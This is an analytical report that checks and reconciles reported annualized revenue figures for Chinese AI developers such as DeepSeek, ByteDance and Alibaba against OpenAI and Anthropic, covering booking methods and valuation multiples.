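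DeepSeek's loss of 715 million yuan covers the same seven months as its revenue of 475 million yuan. It lost 935 million yuan in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Over the same seven months it also spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, including server rentals and chip purchases. The revenue and loss imply net costs of only about 1.2 billion yuan, so roughly nine-tenths of the infrastructure spending has not yet counted toward the loss. Much of that spending presumably bought equipment whose cost DeepSeek will spread over several years, so its losses could grow even if sales do well.

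### Whether $500 million fits the reported revenue

DeepSeek's revenue over the seven months averaged $10.1 million a month, equivalent to $121 million a year. That is about a quarter of $500 million. The two figures can both be correct because the company is growing so fast, but the seven-month total limits how long DeepSeek can have been earning at the higher rate.

DeepSeek can hardly have reached the reported range of $400 million to $500 million a year before late June. At $500 million a year, it would sell $41.7 million of services a month, and two such months would bring in $83 million, more than it earned from January through July. At $400 million a year, June and July together would bring in $67 million, leaving only $4 million for January through May. That is $0.8 million a month, barely above the 2025 average of about $0.6 million. The people who spoke to The Information by July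 14 were therefore probably annualizing a few weeks of sales, or even a few days.

If DeepSeek's revenue had grown at a steady monthly rate, its annualized revenue in July would have been about $330 million, less than the $450 million figure. Sacra estimates that DeepSeek was earning $12 million a year, or $1 million a month, at the end of 2025. Revenue would then have to grow about 61% a month to total $70.7 million over the seven months through July, with $27.7 million in July itself. To reach an annualized $450 million in July with the same seven-month total, DeepSeek would have had to grow more slowly in the spring and then jump in early summer.

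Moonshot's experience with K3 shows that such a jump is possible. The higher figure might also include API credit that customers had paid for but not yet used, which companies would not normally count as revenue. The two reports are compatible only if sales rose very late in the period, so 张 goes too far in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* by treating the seven-month revenue as confirmation of the $400 million to $500 million range.

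### Why later reports give $1 billion

According to Zhang's summary, Epoch AI puts DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion as of September, twice Rhodium's figure. The figures probably differ because they are from different dates. The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reports a rise to $1 billion from less than $500 million a few months earlier, which two people with direct knowledge attributed partly to a recent price increase.

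Sacra also dates the $1 billion figure to September. The size of DeepSeek's funding round supports that date, because The Information still described the round as $7.5 billion, but in the second week of October Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion.

DeepSeek raised its API prices on August 17 and introduced separate rates for peak and off-peak hours. For V4-Flash, the smaller of its two main models, the price of a million output tokens rose from 2 yuan to 9 yuan at peak times and 4.5 yuan off-peak. The price of new input (text the system has not recently processed) rose from 1 yuan to 3 yuan at peak times and 1.5 yuan off-peak. Output from the larger V4-Pro rose from $0.87 to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 off-peak.

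Revenue could therefore have doubled without any increase in use, and would have more than doubled if customers had kept buying the same mix of tokens, mostly at peak times. The $1 billion figure is thus weak evidence that demand for DeepSeek's own API grew in late summer. Some customers may have left or moved their work to cheaper hours.

Rhodium's figure was about two months old when the report came out, and a large price increase had taken effect in the meantime. Even a figure for August would be hard to interpret, because the month was split almost evenly between old and new prices. If revenue doubled on the day of the increase, August as a whole would annualize to around $700 million.

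### Why DeepSeek earned so little for so long

DeepSeek became world-famous in January 2025 with its R1 model, but its revenue for that year was only about $7 million. Soon after it became famous, the company calculated that one day's use of its models would bring in $562,027 if it charged for all of it, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. That would be about $205 million a year, some 30 times its actual 2025 revenue. DeepSeek cautioned that its real revenue was "substantially lower" because it charged for only some of its services, which helps explain the gap.

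The chatbot that made DeepSeek famous was free, and API prices were low. The app now has about 130 million monthly users, according to QuestMobile, but free users add costs and no subscription revenue. Developers can also run the open-weight models elsewhere, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

For years DeepSeek lived off the stock trading of High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund, according to 虎嗅网, so it needed sales less urgently than Moonshot or MiniMax did. DeepSeek also devotes its computing power mainly to research, with more than 70% going to training models rather than serving customers, according to Zhang's summary of Epoch AI's report.

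Training has since become too expensive for that arrangement. DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on infrastructure in seven months, 23 times its revenue. At that rate it would spend about $2.8 billion in a year, and even annualized revenue of $1 billion would cover little more than a third of that. "We simply can't afford to train the largest models," its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in remarks reported by Stan in November.

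DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in June, its first outside funding, and began a second round almost immediately. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek was about to appoint Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer and had hired CITIC Securities for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market. Some investors told the press that cash flow could not justify DeepSeek's valuation, which they saw as a bet on artificial general intelligence. If so, DeepSeek has less reason than Moonshot to exaggerate its sales.

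### How firm the two figures are

Moonshot's annualized revenue figure of $1 billion comes from what the company told investors, and there are no published accounts to check it against. The figure is consistent with the company's earlier growth and a strong model release. If Moonshot annualized only the last days of August, the annualized figure for the whole month would be about $800 million, so a reasonable range for August is $800 million to $1 billion.

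More is known about DeepSeek than about Moonshot, but Rhodium's $500 million estimate for DeepSeek is weaker than its Moonshot figure. It is at the top of the range of about $330 million to $500 million that the reported revenue and the leaked run rate together support for July. The best estimate for September is $1 billion, but this again depends on unnamed sources, and Sacra and Epoch AI may well have relied on the same ones.

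These doubts hardly affect the comparison with the United States. Using the low end for both companies would reduce Rhodium's total from $10.7 billion to about $10.3 billion, or 9.8% of the US figure. Using $1 billion for each would raise the total to $11.2 billion, or 10.7% of the US figure.

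## ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou: AI revenue inside larger companies

ByteDance, Alibaba and Kuaishou account for about $6.8 billion of Rhodium Group's $10.7 billion revenue estimate, or nearly two-thirds. All three earn most of their money from other businesses, so their AI figures depend on which revenue is counted as AI revenue.

Suppose a retailer wants Alibaba's Qwen model to answer customers' questions. It can send each question to Qwen through Alibaba's cloud and pay by the token, which gives Alibaba model-as-a-service (MaaS) revenue. Or it can download Qwen for free, rent servers from Alibaba and run the model itself. Alibaba then records the money as cloud computing revenue, even though the model does the same work. If Alibaba also uses AI to improve the ads the retailer buys on Alibaba's shopping sites, it records any gain as advertising revenue.

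An analyst could reasonably count only the first of these, the first two or all three. This is much less of a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic because nearly all their revenue comes from subscriptions and API sales.

### Whether ByteDance's $4 billion is a run rate or a target

The $4 billion figure is a run rate that became public on July 30, 2026, when ByteDance reorganized its AI business. *字节跳动To B战略升级* (杨, 2026) reported that the large-model business had reached an ARR of $4 billion, calculated from average consumption in July. 财新网 published the same figure that morning in *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). Rhodium's entry for ByteDance lists the same amount and month.

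Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, earned about 1.5 billion yuan from MaaS in 2025, according to 王 in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*. Zhang's summary of Epoch AI's report gives this figure as $221 million. At the end of 2025, the division's target for 2026 was 10 billion yuan. It raised the target to 15 billion yuan (about $2.2 billion) in April and was still raising it each month in June. Zhang's summary gives the latest target as $4 billion.

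So there are probably two different $4 billion figures, July's annualized revenue and the total revenue ByteDance hopes to book in 2026. The target in the summary may be a mislabeled run rate, but a target of that size is believable. At July's pace, Volcano Engine would earn about 13.6 billion yuan in the second half alone, so the April target of 15 billion was already too low. 36Kr also reported in June that Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, had set a MaaS target each January for three years that the team thought impossible, and that each was nearly met by midyear.

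A $4 billion target for the calendar year is much more ambitious than a $4 billion run rate in July. July's sales were about $333 million. If the first half brought in $1 billion, which is a generous guess, ByteDance would need $3 billion in the second half, an average of $500 million a month. Sales would reach that total if they grew about 16% a month from July, which would put December's annualized sales above $8 billion.

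If the July run rate were a mistake and $4 billion were only a target, the best evidence of ByteDance's actual revenue would come from Seedance, its video-generation model, which was bringing in more than 1 billion yuan a month by early June. Tan told 36Kr that Seedance had contributed more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue in 2026, 张 and 邓 (2026) reported in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*. Total MaaS revenue was therefore roughly 1 billion to 2 billion yuan a month, or $1.8 billion to $3.6 billion a year. That range would reduce Rhodium's total to between $8.5 billion and $10.3 billion, or 8% to 10% of the US figure.

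The July figure works out to about 2.3 billion yuan a month, slightly above that range. The difference is reasonable given how fast the business is growing and that the July figure is from a month or two later.

### What ByteDance's figure includes

About nine-tenths of the $4 billion run rate comes from businesses, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026). The article pieced this together from public reports because ByteDance has not published a breakdown. The low consumer share is plausible because the Doubao chatbot had 200 million daily users in the first half of 2026 but earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly in commissions from Douyin's online shop. That is at most $54 million a year, or a little over 1% of the run rate. Paid Doubao subscriptions were just starting.

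The word "consumption" in the July announcement leaves some doubt about whether ByteDance's revenue figure includes its own use. Volcano Engine also serves ByteDance's own products, and its published count of 180 trillion tokens a day includes internal use and the Doubao app. If the revenue figure also includes the value of internal use, it overstates sales to outsiders, perhaps by a lot, since Doubao alone uses tens of millions of yuan of computing a day. But Seedance's sales suggest that ByteDance could reach close to $4 billion from outside customers alone.

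ByteDance's office software, Feishu, will make it harder to separate AI revenue from software revenue. The July reorganization made one sales team responsible for both model access and software subscriptions. More than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products. When one contract covers both software and AI, ByteDance has to decide how much of the price is AI revenue.

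杨 also reported that ByteDance's ARR was higher than that of all other Chinese model companies combined. The August article on 虎嗅网 tested this by adding up the latest figures for Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which came to about 20 billion yuan, against 27.2 billion for ByteDance. Some of those figures were a month or two old. According to Rhodium's figures, which are mostly later, the other six companies were together earning $6.7 billion, well above ByteDance's $4 billion.

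Seedance has kept growing since July, especially abroad. In November, 李 (2026) reported in *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三* that overseas customers provided half of its revenue, after nearly fivefold growth in six months. So ByteDance's current run rate is probably higher than the one Rhodium used. Even so, model sales are small for a company whose net profit was about $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

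### Alibaba's $2.4 billion and its larger AI figures

Alibaba reports several AI measures, and the broadest is many times larger than the narrowest. The table shows them as annual rates in dollars, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Measure | Period | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI model and application services | May 2026 | more than $1.2 billion |
| AI applications segment | April to June 2026 | $1.8 billion |
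| Rhodium's figure for Alibaba | August 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| AI-related products | April to June 2026 | $7.3 billion |
| AI cloud and computing services | April to June 2026 | $28.4 billion |

Rhodium's figure fits best with the first line. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on the May results call that annualized revenue from AI models and application services had passed 8 billion yuan, and set a goal of 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) for the end of the year. Rhodium's $2.4 billion, or about 16 billion yuan, is probably an August update of the same measure, since it falls roughly halfway between the May figure and the goal in both time and amount. If so, Alibaba doubled this revenue in three months and would need growth of about 17% a month to reach the goal.

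虎嗅网's article on ByteDance describes the 8 billion yuan as all of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue, including computing power, industry solutions and government projects. That can't be right, because the 8 billion yuan is an annual rate, and China AI Map reports that Alibaba's AI-related products earned 8.97 billion yuan in January through March alone, equivalent to 35.9 billion a year. The 8 billion yuan must cover something much narrower. The article may have confused the annual figure with the similar quarterly one.

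The broader category, "AI-related products", includes Qwen and Alibaba's model platform, Bailian (Model Studio in English), as well as training, inference (running a trained model) and other AI products on its cloud. A company that rents Alibaba's servers to train its own model can add to this revenue without using Qwen. The category brought in $1.82 billion in April through June, the twelfth quarter in a row in which its revenue at least doubled from a year earlier.

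Zhang's figure of $7.1 billion for AI cloud and computing services in the same quarter is broader still. Much of this is presumably ordinary cloud business, because AI-related products make up only about a quarter of the total.

The AI applications segment, which Alibaba reported separately for the first time that quarter, had revenue of 3 billion yuan and an adjusted operating loss of 14 billion, according to 虎嗅网's essay on Rhodium's report. That revenue equals 12 billion yuan a year, more than the 8 billion Wu gave in May for models and applications together. The segment must therefore include revenue that Wu's figure left out, unless sales rose very steeply in June.

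Sources disagree about which of these businesses the $2.4 billion covers. EconoTimes reported in *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* that the figures for Alibaba and ByteDance also include cloud computing and related businesses, but according to Zhang's summary, they mainly reflect MaaS revenue.

Alibaba's results support Zhang. If the figure included cloud computing in general, it would be closer to $28 billion, and even counting only AI-related products would triple the $2.4 billion. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which lists the report that both articles describe, also treats model access as one source of income and cloud computing as part of another, indirect source.

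EconoTimes is right in a limited sense, because the price of a token includes the computing needed to produce it. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that Bailian's revenue covers computing power, data storage and network access as well as the model. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's token prices also include computing, so this doesn't make the Chinese figures broader than the American ones.

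Bailian also sells other developers' models, including GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek, which could lead to a more serious problem, double counting. When a customer uses GLM through Bailian, Alibaba may count the full payment as revenue. If it passes part of that payment to Z.ai, and Z.ai counts that part too, Rhodium's total includes it twice. The overlap was probably small in August, since Z.ai did not expect to record income from its cloud agreements until October, but it could grow.

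Using Alibaba's $7.3 billion in revenue from AI-related products instead of $2.4 billion would raise Rhodium's total to $15.6 billion, about 15% of the US figure. But that would be a poor comparison because it would include server rental for Alibaba and not for Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

### Kling's revenue and the amount left for Kuaishou

Kuaishou's figure is easier to interpret because it apparently covers a single business, Kling. Kling's annualized second-quarter revenue is about $0.51 billion, only about $0.1 billion more than the roughly $0.4 billion left for Kuaishou in Rhodium's total.

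Kling may have grown very little in the spring. Its annualized revenue of nearly $500 million in March implies about 280 million yuan for that month, and the second quarter averaged about 283 million a month. First-quarter revenue of about 650 million yuan leaves only around 185 million a month for January and February, so sales seem to have jumped in March and then leveled off. If so, a March figure is less out of date for Kling than for Z.ai or Moonshot. The March figure may instead have been annualized from a few unusually good days, in which case growth was steadier than it looks.

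ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 in February, which may have made it harder for Kling to win new customers. By early June, Seedance was earning more than three times as much a month as Kling had averaged in the second quarter. Kling got 75% of its March ARR from outside China. Seedance built its overseas business later, as its early growth came mainly from China and some other Asian markets, before ByteDance had fully opened the international API.

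### Why Tencent and Baidu are missing

Rhodium includes Tencent and Baidu in its investment survey but not in its revenue list. It gives no reason in its summary, but it probably left them out because neither company discloses a comparable number. China AI Map notes that Tencent does not report revenue from its Hunyuan models separately. Tencent's model revenue is part of a much larger business that includes cloud computing and other services for companies.

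ByteDance's entry supports this explanation. In June, China AI Map listed ByteDance's AI revenue as "Not disclosed" too. If Rhodium had compiled its list that month, it might have left out the biggest Chinese seller of AI models. Rhodium's list seems to depend on which companies have released a figure as well as which earn the most.

Tencent and Baidu earn money from AI demand. 钛媒体's *MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么* reports that Baidu's revenue from renting out AI chips in the cloud rose 184% in the first quarter. Tencent's revenue from services to businesses rose 20%, which management attributed to AI. These figures reflect demand for computing and don't measure how much customers spent on either company's models. 李 reports that Tencent is also one of Seedance's three largest customers in China.

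Leaving them out makes the Chinese total too low, though probably not by enough to change the comparison much. Each additional $1 billion of annualized revenue would raise the Chinese total, as a share of the US figure, by about one percentage point. Omitting smaller developers matters less. StepFun, for example, expected revenue of about $165 million in 2026.

### Income from advertising and cloud computing

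Short dramas made with AI show how ByteDance can earn money from a model beyond its MaaS revenue. These dramas are series of very short episodes watched on phones, and a conventional production can cost from hundreds of thousands of yuan to more than a million. Studios now use Seedance for scenery, complicated transitions and more distant shots where the actors' lips don't have to match the words. According to 王, a few hours of work on prompts can replace several days of filming.

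The studio pays Volcano Engine to generate the video, and that payment counts toward the $4 billion. It then releases the drama on Douyin or Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app, and buys advertising on Douyin to attract an audience. ByteDance earns money from the studio again, but its AI revenue doesn't include the ad sales. 张 and 邓 report that Douyin and Hongguo have also increased their support for AI dramas, which encourages studios to make more of them and buy more video generation.

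Zhang reports that studios released about 128,000 dramas in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them made with AI, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. According to an industry insider, spending by advertisers of AI dramas on ByteDance's platforms peaked at about 120 million yuan a day. A year of spending at that rate would total about $6.5 billion, more than the annualized revenue of ByteDance's model business.

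The extra income from AI is certainly smaller than that, because a peak day isn't typical of a year and some studios would have advertised conventional dramas anyway. Some evidence suggests that AI dramas mostly added to the market. At most about 6,400 dramas in the first quarter were made without AI, while releases of all kinds averaged about 8,250 a quarter in 2025. Conventional production may have shrunk a little, but by far less than AI production grew. But the number of dramas doesn't show how much advertising money was new, because AI dramas may take viewers and ad spending from other videos on Douyin.

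Tencent's AI revenue is harder to measure because AI improves ads the company was already selling. Its advertising revenue in the second quarter was about 7.9 billion yuan higher than a year earlier, or roughly $4.7 billion at an annual rate. If AI caused 25% of that increase, its contribution would be about $1.2 billion a year, more than Rhodium's figure for Moonshot. But Tencent has not published AI's share of the increase, and advertising revenue can also grow because people spend more time in its apps or because advertisers have bigger budgets.

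Alibaba's main indirect gain is in cloud computing. Wu argues that free Qwen models bring in cloud customers, since people who download a model still need computers to run it. Revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 45% from a year earlier in the second quarter, an increase of about $2.2 billion. Revenue from AI-related products at least doubled to $1.82 billion, contributing at least $0.9 billion, or about two-fifths, of that increase. Some of those customers came for Alibaba's computing power and would have rented it without Qwen.

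American companies also earn indirect income from AI that the $105 billion excludes. Google and Meta use AI in their advertising businesses, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power to AI customers. Adding indirect income only for Chinese companies would make the gap look smaller than it is.

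## The OpenAI and Anthropic figures, and what the valuation multiples imply

The $105 billion for the two American companies combines $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026 and $65 billion for Anthropic in July. Both figures became public through the press, like those for Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic has since published accounts ahead of a stock market listing, so its figure can now be checked, but OpenAI has not published accounts.

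### OpenAI's $40 billion, and the $70 billion that followed

Bloomberg reported on August 13 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) and several Chinese outlets repeated the figure. OpenAI declined to comment, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had published a figure of more than $20 billion for the end of 2025, so the run rate had roughly doubled in under eight months.

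Bloomberg had also seen an internal memo, according to which annualized revenue was more than 20% higher in July than in June and business with corporate customers grew 32%. 鲍, in *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, attributes much of the recent growth to corporate demand for AI agents, including the coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work, which handles a wider range of tasks.

The memo helps explain why Bloomberg's $40 billion figure is so far above the second quarter's annual rate of $27 billion. Revenue was growing a little under 6% a month in the spring, and at that pace June's revenue would annualize to about $28 billion. July's 20% rise brings the annual rate to $34 billion, and another 20% rise in August would bring it to $41 billion. Bloomberg's figure therefore fits the quarterly revenue if July's growth continued into August. The story came out before mid-August, so the sources must have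 annualized a few recent weeks.

OpenAI's latest reported run rate is much higher. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on September 29, put it at almost $70 billion, up more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Revenue from businesses had more than doubled over the same period.

The $70 billion figure is harder to reconcile with the earlier numbers. If it is 70% more than the starting point, OpenAI was at $41 billion at the beginning of July, but the quarterly revenue suggests about $28 billion. Growth from $28 billion would be 150%, which would be odd to describe as "more than 70%". The people who spoke to Axios may have used a later starting point or a broader definition of revenue. The $70 billion figure is good evidence that OpenAI kept growing fast, but it is less certain than the $40 billion figure.

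OpenAI's own accounts would settle the matter, but they may stay private for some time. The company confidentially submitted a draft listing document on June 8. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026, 虎嗅网 reports. He said AI safety conditions made the timing wrong and that the company was under no financial pressure to list.

### Checking Anthropic's $65 billion against its prospectus

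You and Bye write that Anthropic "reportedly" reached $65 billion by the end of July, and Mills credits the figure to The New York Times and other outlets. Neither identifies who supplied it. According to 鲍, the last figure Anthropic itself announced was $47 billion, in May.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, is dated October 26. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that it shows revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Bloomberg separately reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts that at 45% growth over three months, a rate that can be used to split first-half revenue into quarters.

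| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | about $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $67 billion |

The $47 billion announced in May almost exactly matches annualized second-quarter revenue. The $65 billion also holds up, though its meaning is ambiguous. It fits steady growth if it was the rate in the last days of July. At 45% growth a quarter, or about 13% a month, annualized revenue would be $59 billion for July as a whole, $63 billion at the end of July and $76 billion for September.

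If Anthropic earned revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion throughout July, it took in $5.4 billion that month. That leaves $11.4 billion for August and September together, so revenue grew only about 3% a month and reached an annual rate of around $69 billion in September. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had a weak third quarter because customers disliked some of its models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that AI use dips in the summer. Quarterly totals don't show which of the two possibilities is correct, but in both, July's revenue was within about 10% of the reported figure.

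The S-1 also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put in the headline. The loss has little to do with sales, since $72.4 billion of it consists of non-cash charges, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. Anthropic had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year.

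By September, OpenAI and Anthropic were probably bringing in revenue at a combined rate of about $140 billion a year, a third more than the $105 billion. According to 虎嗅网, the New York Times reported that Anthropic alone expected to pass $100 billion by the end of the year, which would take growth of about 10% to 13% a month from September. The Chinese companies were growing too, so comparing their $10.7 billion with the September figure would exaggerate the gap.

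### What happens to a $100 sale through a cloud partner

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which takes a cut. As You and Bye note, Anthropic includes that cut in its revenue (gross booking) and OpenAI leaves it out (net booking). If a customer paid $100 and the cloud provider kept $20, for example, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI would report $80.

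| | Gross booking (Anthropic) | Net booking (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Developer's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud provider's cut, recorded as a cost | $20 | $0 |
| Left for the developer | $80 | $80 |

Both developers keep the same $80, but Anthropic's revenue looks 25% larger. The difference grows quickly as the provider's cut increases. Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from selling Kimi K3. At 30%, Moonshot would record $30 from a $100 sale with net booking and $100 with gross booking.

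Converting a company's total from one method to the other takes two numbers: the share $s$ of its recorded revenue that comes through cloud partners, and the fraction $k$ of the customer's payment that the partners keep. For Anthropic's revenue $A$ and OpenAI's revenue $O$,

$$A_{\text{net}} = A\,(1-sk), \qquad O_{\text{gross}} = O\left(1+\frac{sk}{1-k}\right),$$

where $s$ and $k$ can differ between the companies.

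In June, China AI Map estimated that OpenAI's run rate of $25 billion would be about $33 billion on a gross basis, or 32% more. The same adjustment to the August figure gives $53 billion and raises the American total to about $118 billion. If Anthropic's revenue were instead put on a net basis, and half of it came through partners that kept 30%, its $65 billion would fall to about $55 billion and the American total to $95 billion. Depending on the adjustment, Rhodium's Chinese total would be 9.1% or 11.2% of the American one, compared with 10.2% as published.

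A different booking method can't close the gap. The American total would have to fall from $105 billion to about $71 billion for the Chinese total to reach even 15% of it. That would require Anthropic to be passing more than half of its revenue to cloud providers.

Counting revenue before the cloud provider's cut, for both OpenAI and Anthropic, better measures how much customers spend on their models. Net revenue is more useful for Rhodium's question of how companies pay for their expansion, because a developer can't spend the cloud provider's cut. The choice matters less for ByteDance and Alibaba, which sell their models mainly through clouds they own.

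### Working back from the multiples to revenue

A valuation multiple is a company's valuation divided by its annualized revenue. 凤凰网 lists five multiples from Rhodium's report. Multiplying each by Rhodium's revenue figure for that company should give the valuation Rhodium used, if it calculated the multiple from that figure.

| Company | Multiple | Rhodium's revenue figure | Implied valuation | Reported valuation |
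|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34 | $40 billion | $1,360 billion | $852 billion (March) |
| Anthropic | 21 | $65 billion | $1,365 billion | about $965 billion (May) |
| Z.ai | 46 | $1.6 billion | $74 billion | $65 billion to $80 billion (June) |
| Moonshot | 50 | $1.0 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion (August) |
| DeepSeek | 163 | $0.5 billion | $82 billion | $74 billion (September) |

The Chinese multiples match the reported figures well. Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is 50 times its $1 billion in revenue, and both figures are from August. Z.ai is publicly traded, so its valuation depends on the date. China AI Map showed a market value of $64.9 billion around June, and The Next Web (2026) put it at about $80 billion on June 8, so $74 billion in August is plausible.

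DeepSeek's valuation multiple of 163 implies revenue of about $454 million at a valuation of $74 billion. It is consistent with the full $500 million if Rhodium added the $7.4 billion DeepSeek was raising, for what Epoch AI calls a "post-money" valuation of $81.4 billion.

The multiples for OpenAI and Anthropic are inconsistent with Rhodium's own revenue figures. They match the companies' spring valuations only if revenue was much lower than those figures. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation divided by its multiple of 34 implies revenue of $25 billion, and Anthropic's $965 billion divided by 21 implies $46 billion.

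Those figures are close to what the companies were earning at the time. A Caixin cover story reposted by Global Neighbours reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. It puts Anthropic's valuation at $900 billion before new money and its annualized revenue at about $45 billion. China AI Map dates Anthropic's valuation of roughly $965 billion to May 28. In its June comparison, it divided $852 billion by $25 billion to get 34 for OpenAI, and $965 billion by $47 billion to get 20.5 for Anthropic, which rounds to Rhodium's 21.

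Press accounts of Rhodium's report don't give the valuations behind the American multiples. Rhodium, or a source it relied on, most likely paired spring valuations with spring revenue, since those numbers reproduce both multiples. Newer valuations of about $1.36 trillion for each company would also fit, but that requires assuming Rhodium had them. If the multiples do rest on spring numbers, the report uses revenue of $40 billion and $65 billion for the revenue comparison but about $25 billion and $46 billion for the multiples.

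### Whether the Chinese and American multiples are comparable

Multiples from May and August are hard to compare when revenue is growing this fast. The press accounts give no multiple for MiniMax, but The Next Web put its market value at about $20 billion in early June. That is 66 times its annualized revenue for the second quarter ($301 million) but only 25 times its August figure ($800 million). MiniMax's multiple is therefore either above Moonshot's or well below OpenAI's, depending on which revenue figure is used.

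Moonshot's multiple has also changed a lot, from about 180 in March to 100 in April, 105 in June and 50 in August. These multiples, calculated from reported valuations and revenue, are rough because the revenue figures are only thresholds. 虎嗅网 writes that Moonshot's valuation rose faster than its revenue, from about $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August. Since March, however, revenue has grown faster, increasing about tenfold while the valuation has not quite tripled.

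It is fairer to compare Chinese and American multiples from the same season. In the spring, Moonshot's multiple of about 100 was three times OpenAI's and nearly five times Anthropic's. The American multiples for August are uncertain because nobody had published valuations for that month. They would be 21 for OpenAI and 15 for Anthropic if the spring valuations had not changed, or 34 and 21 if valuations had grown as fast as revenue. Moonshot's 50 and Z.ai's 46 are higher in either case. The claim that investors pay more for a dollar of Chinese revenue therefore holds, but the size of the premium is uncertain.

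Differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic book revenue also distort the comparison between them. If OpenAI's revenue is counted gross, which China AI Map estimates at $33 billion, its spring multiple falls from 34 to 26, and its lead over Anthropic's multiple shrinks by more than half.

The remaining difference is the reverse of what PitchBook (2026) recommended early in the year. It argued that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue was worth roughly $2.20 of OpenAI's, because more of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses on multiyear contracts. It also estimated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending over 40% more than a year before, compared with about 15% more for OpenAI's. At the time, Anthropic's multiple was 27, based on a valuation of $380 billion and revenue of $14 billion. By May its valuation had grown about two and a half times, but its revenue had more than tripled, so the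 multiple fell.

### What a high multiple shows about expected growth

Investors who pay 163 times revenue for DeepSeek clearly don't expect its revenue to stay where it is. A simple calculation shows how much growth a multiple requires. Suppose an investor buys at a multiple $M$, wants a return of $r$ a year, and expects the company to trade at an ordinary multiple $m$ after $T$ years. If the company issues no new shares, its revenue must grow by a factor of

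$$G=\frac{M\,(1+r)^T}{m}.$$

To return 20% a year to investors over three years and end up valued at 10 times revenue, DeepSeek would have to increase its revenue to about 28 times the current level. Moonshot would need about 9 times its current revenue, Z.ai 8, OpenAI 6 and Anthropic slightly under 4. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A final valuation of 20 times revenue would halve all of them.

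The growth factors also don't show the difference in size. DeepSeek's annual revenue would have to grow from $0.5 billion to about $14 billion, which is less than Anthropic took in during the third quarter. Anthropic's would have to grow from $46 billion to about $167 billion. Despite its lower multiple, Anthropic would need far more new revenue, over $120 billion a year.

If a company increases its share count by a quarter by selling new shares, each existing share represents a fifth less of the business. The proceeds make up for this only if the company spends them well. Chinese developers have sold large amounts of stock to pay for computing, so the factors above are probably too low for their shareholders.

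A valuation multiple doesn't show whether the expected growth will come from more customers, higher prices or a better way of collecting money. 虎嗅网 argues that investors in the Chinese companies are betting on better collection, through contracts, subscriptions and revenue-sharing deals with customers who now run open-weight models without paying the developers. This is a reasonable account of Moonshot, which is negotiating such deals. It explains DeepSeek less well, since some of its investors describe their stake as a bet on artificial general intelligence, which can justify almost any multiple of current sales.

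DeepSeek's multiple is high partly because of the revenue figure used. At a valuation of $74 billion, the multiple falls from 163 to 74 if it is calculated with the $1 billion of annualized revenue reported for September. The valuation had also been rising. DeepSeek was sounding out investors at about $44 billion in May, according to Caixin Global (2026), and at up to $59 billion in June. Dividing May's valuation by September's annualized revenue gives a multiple of 44, slightly below Z.ai's.

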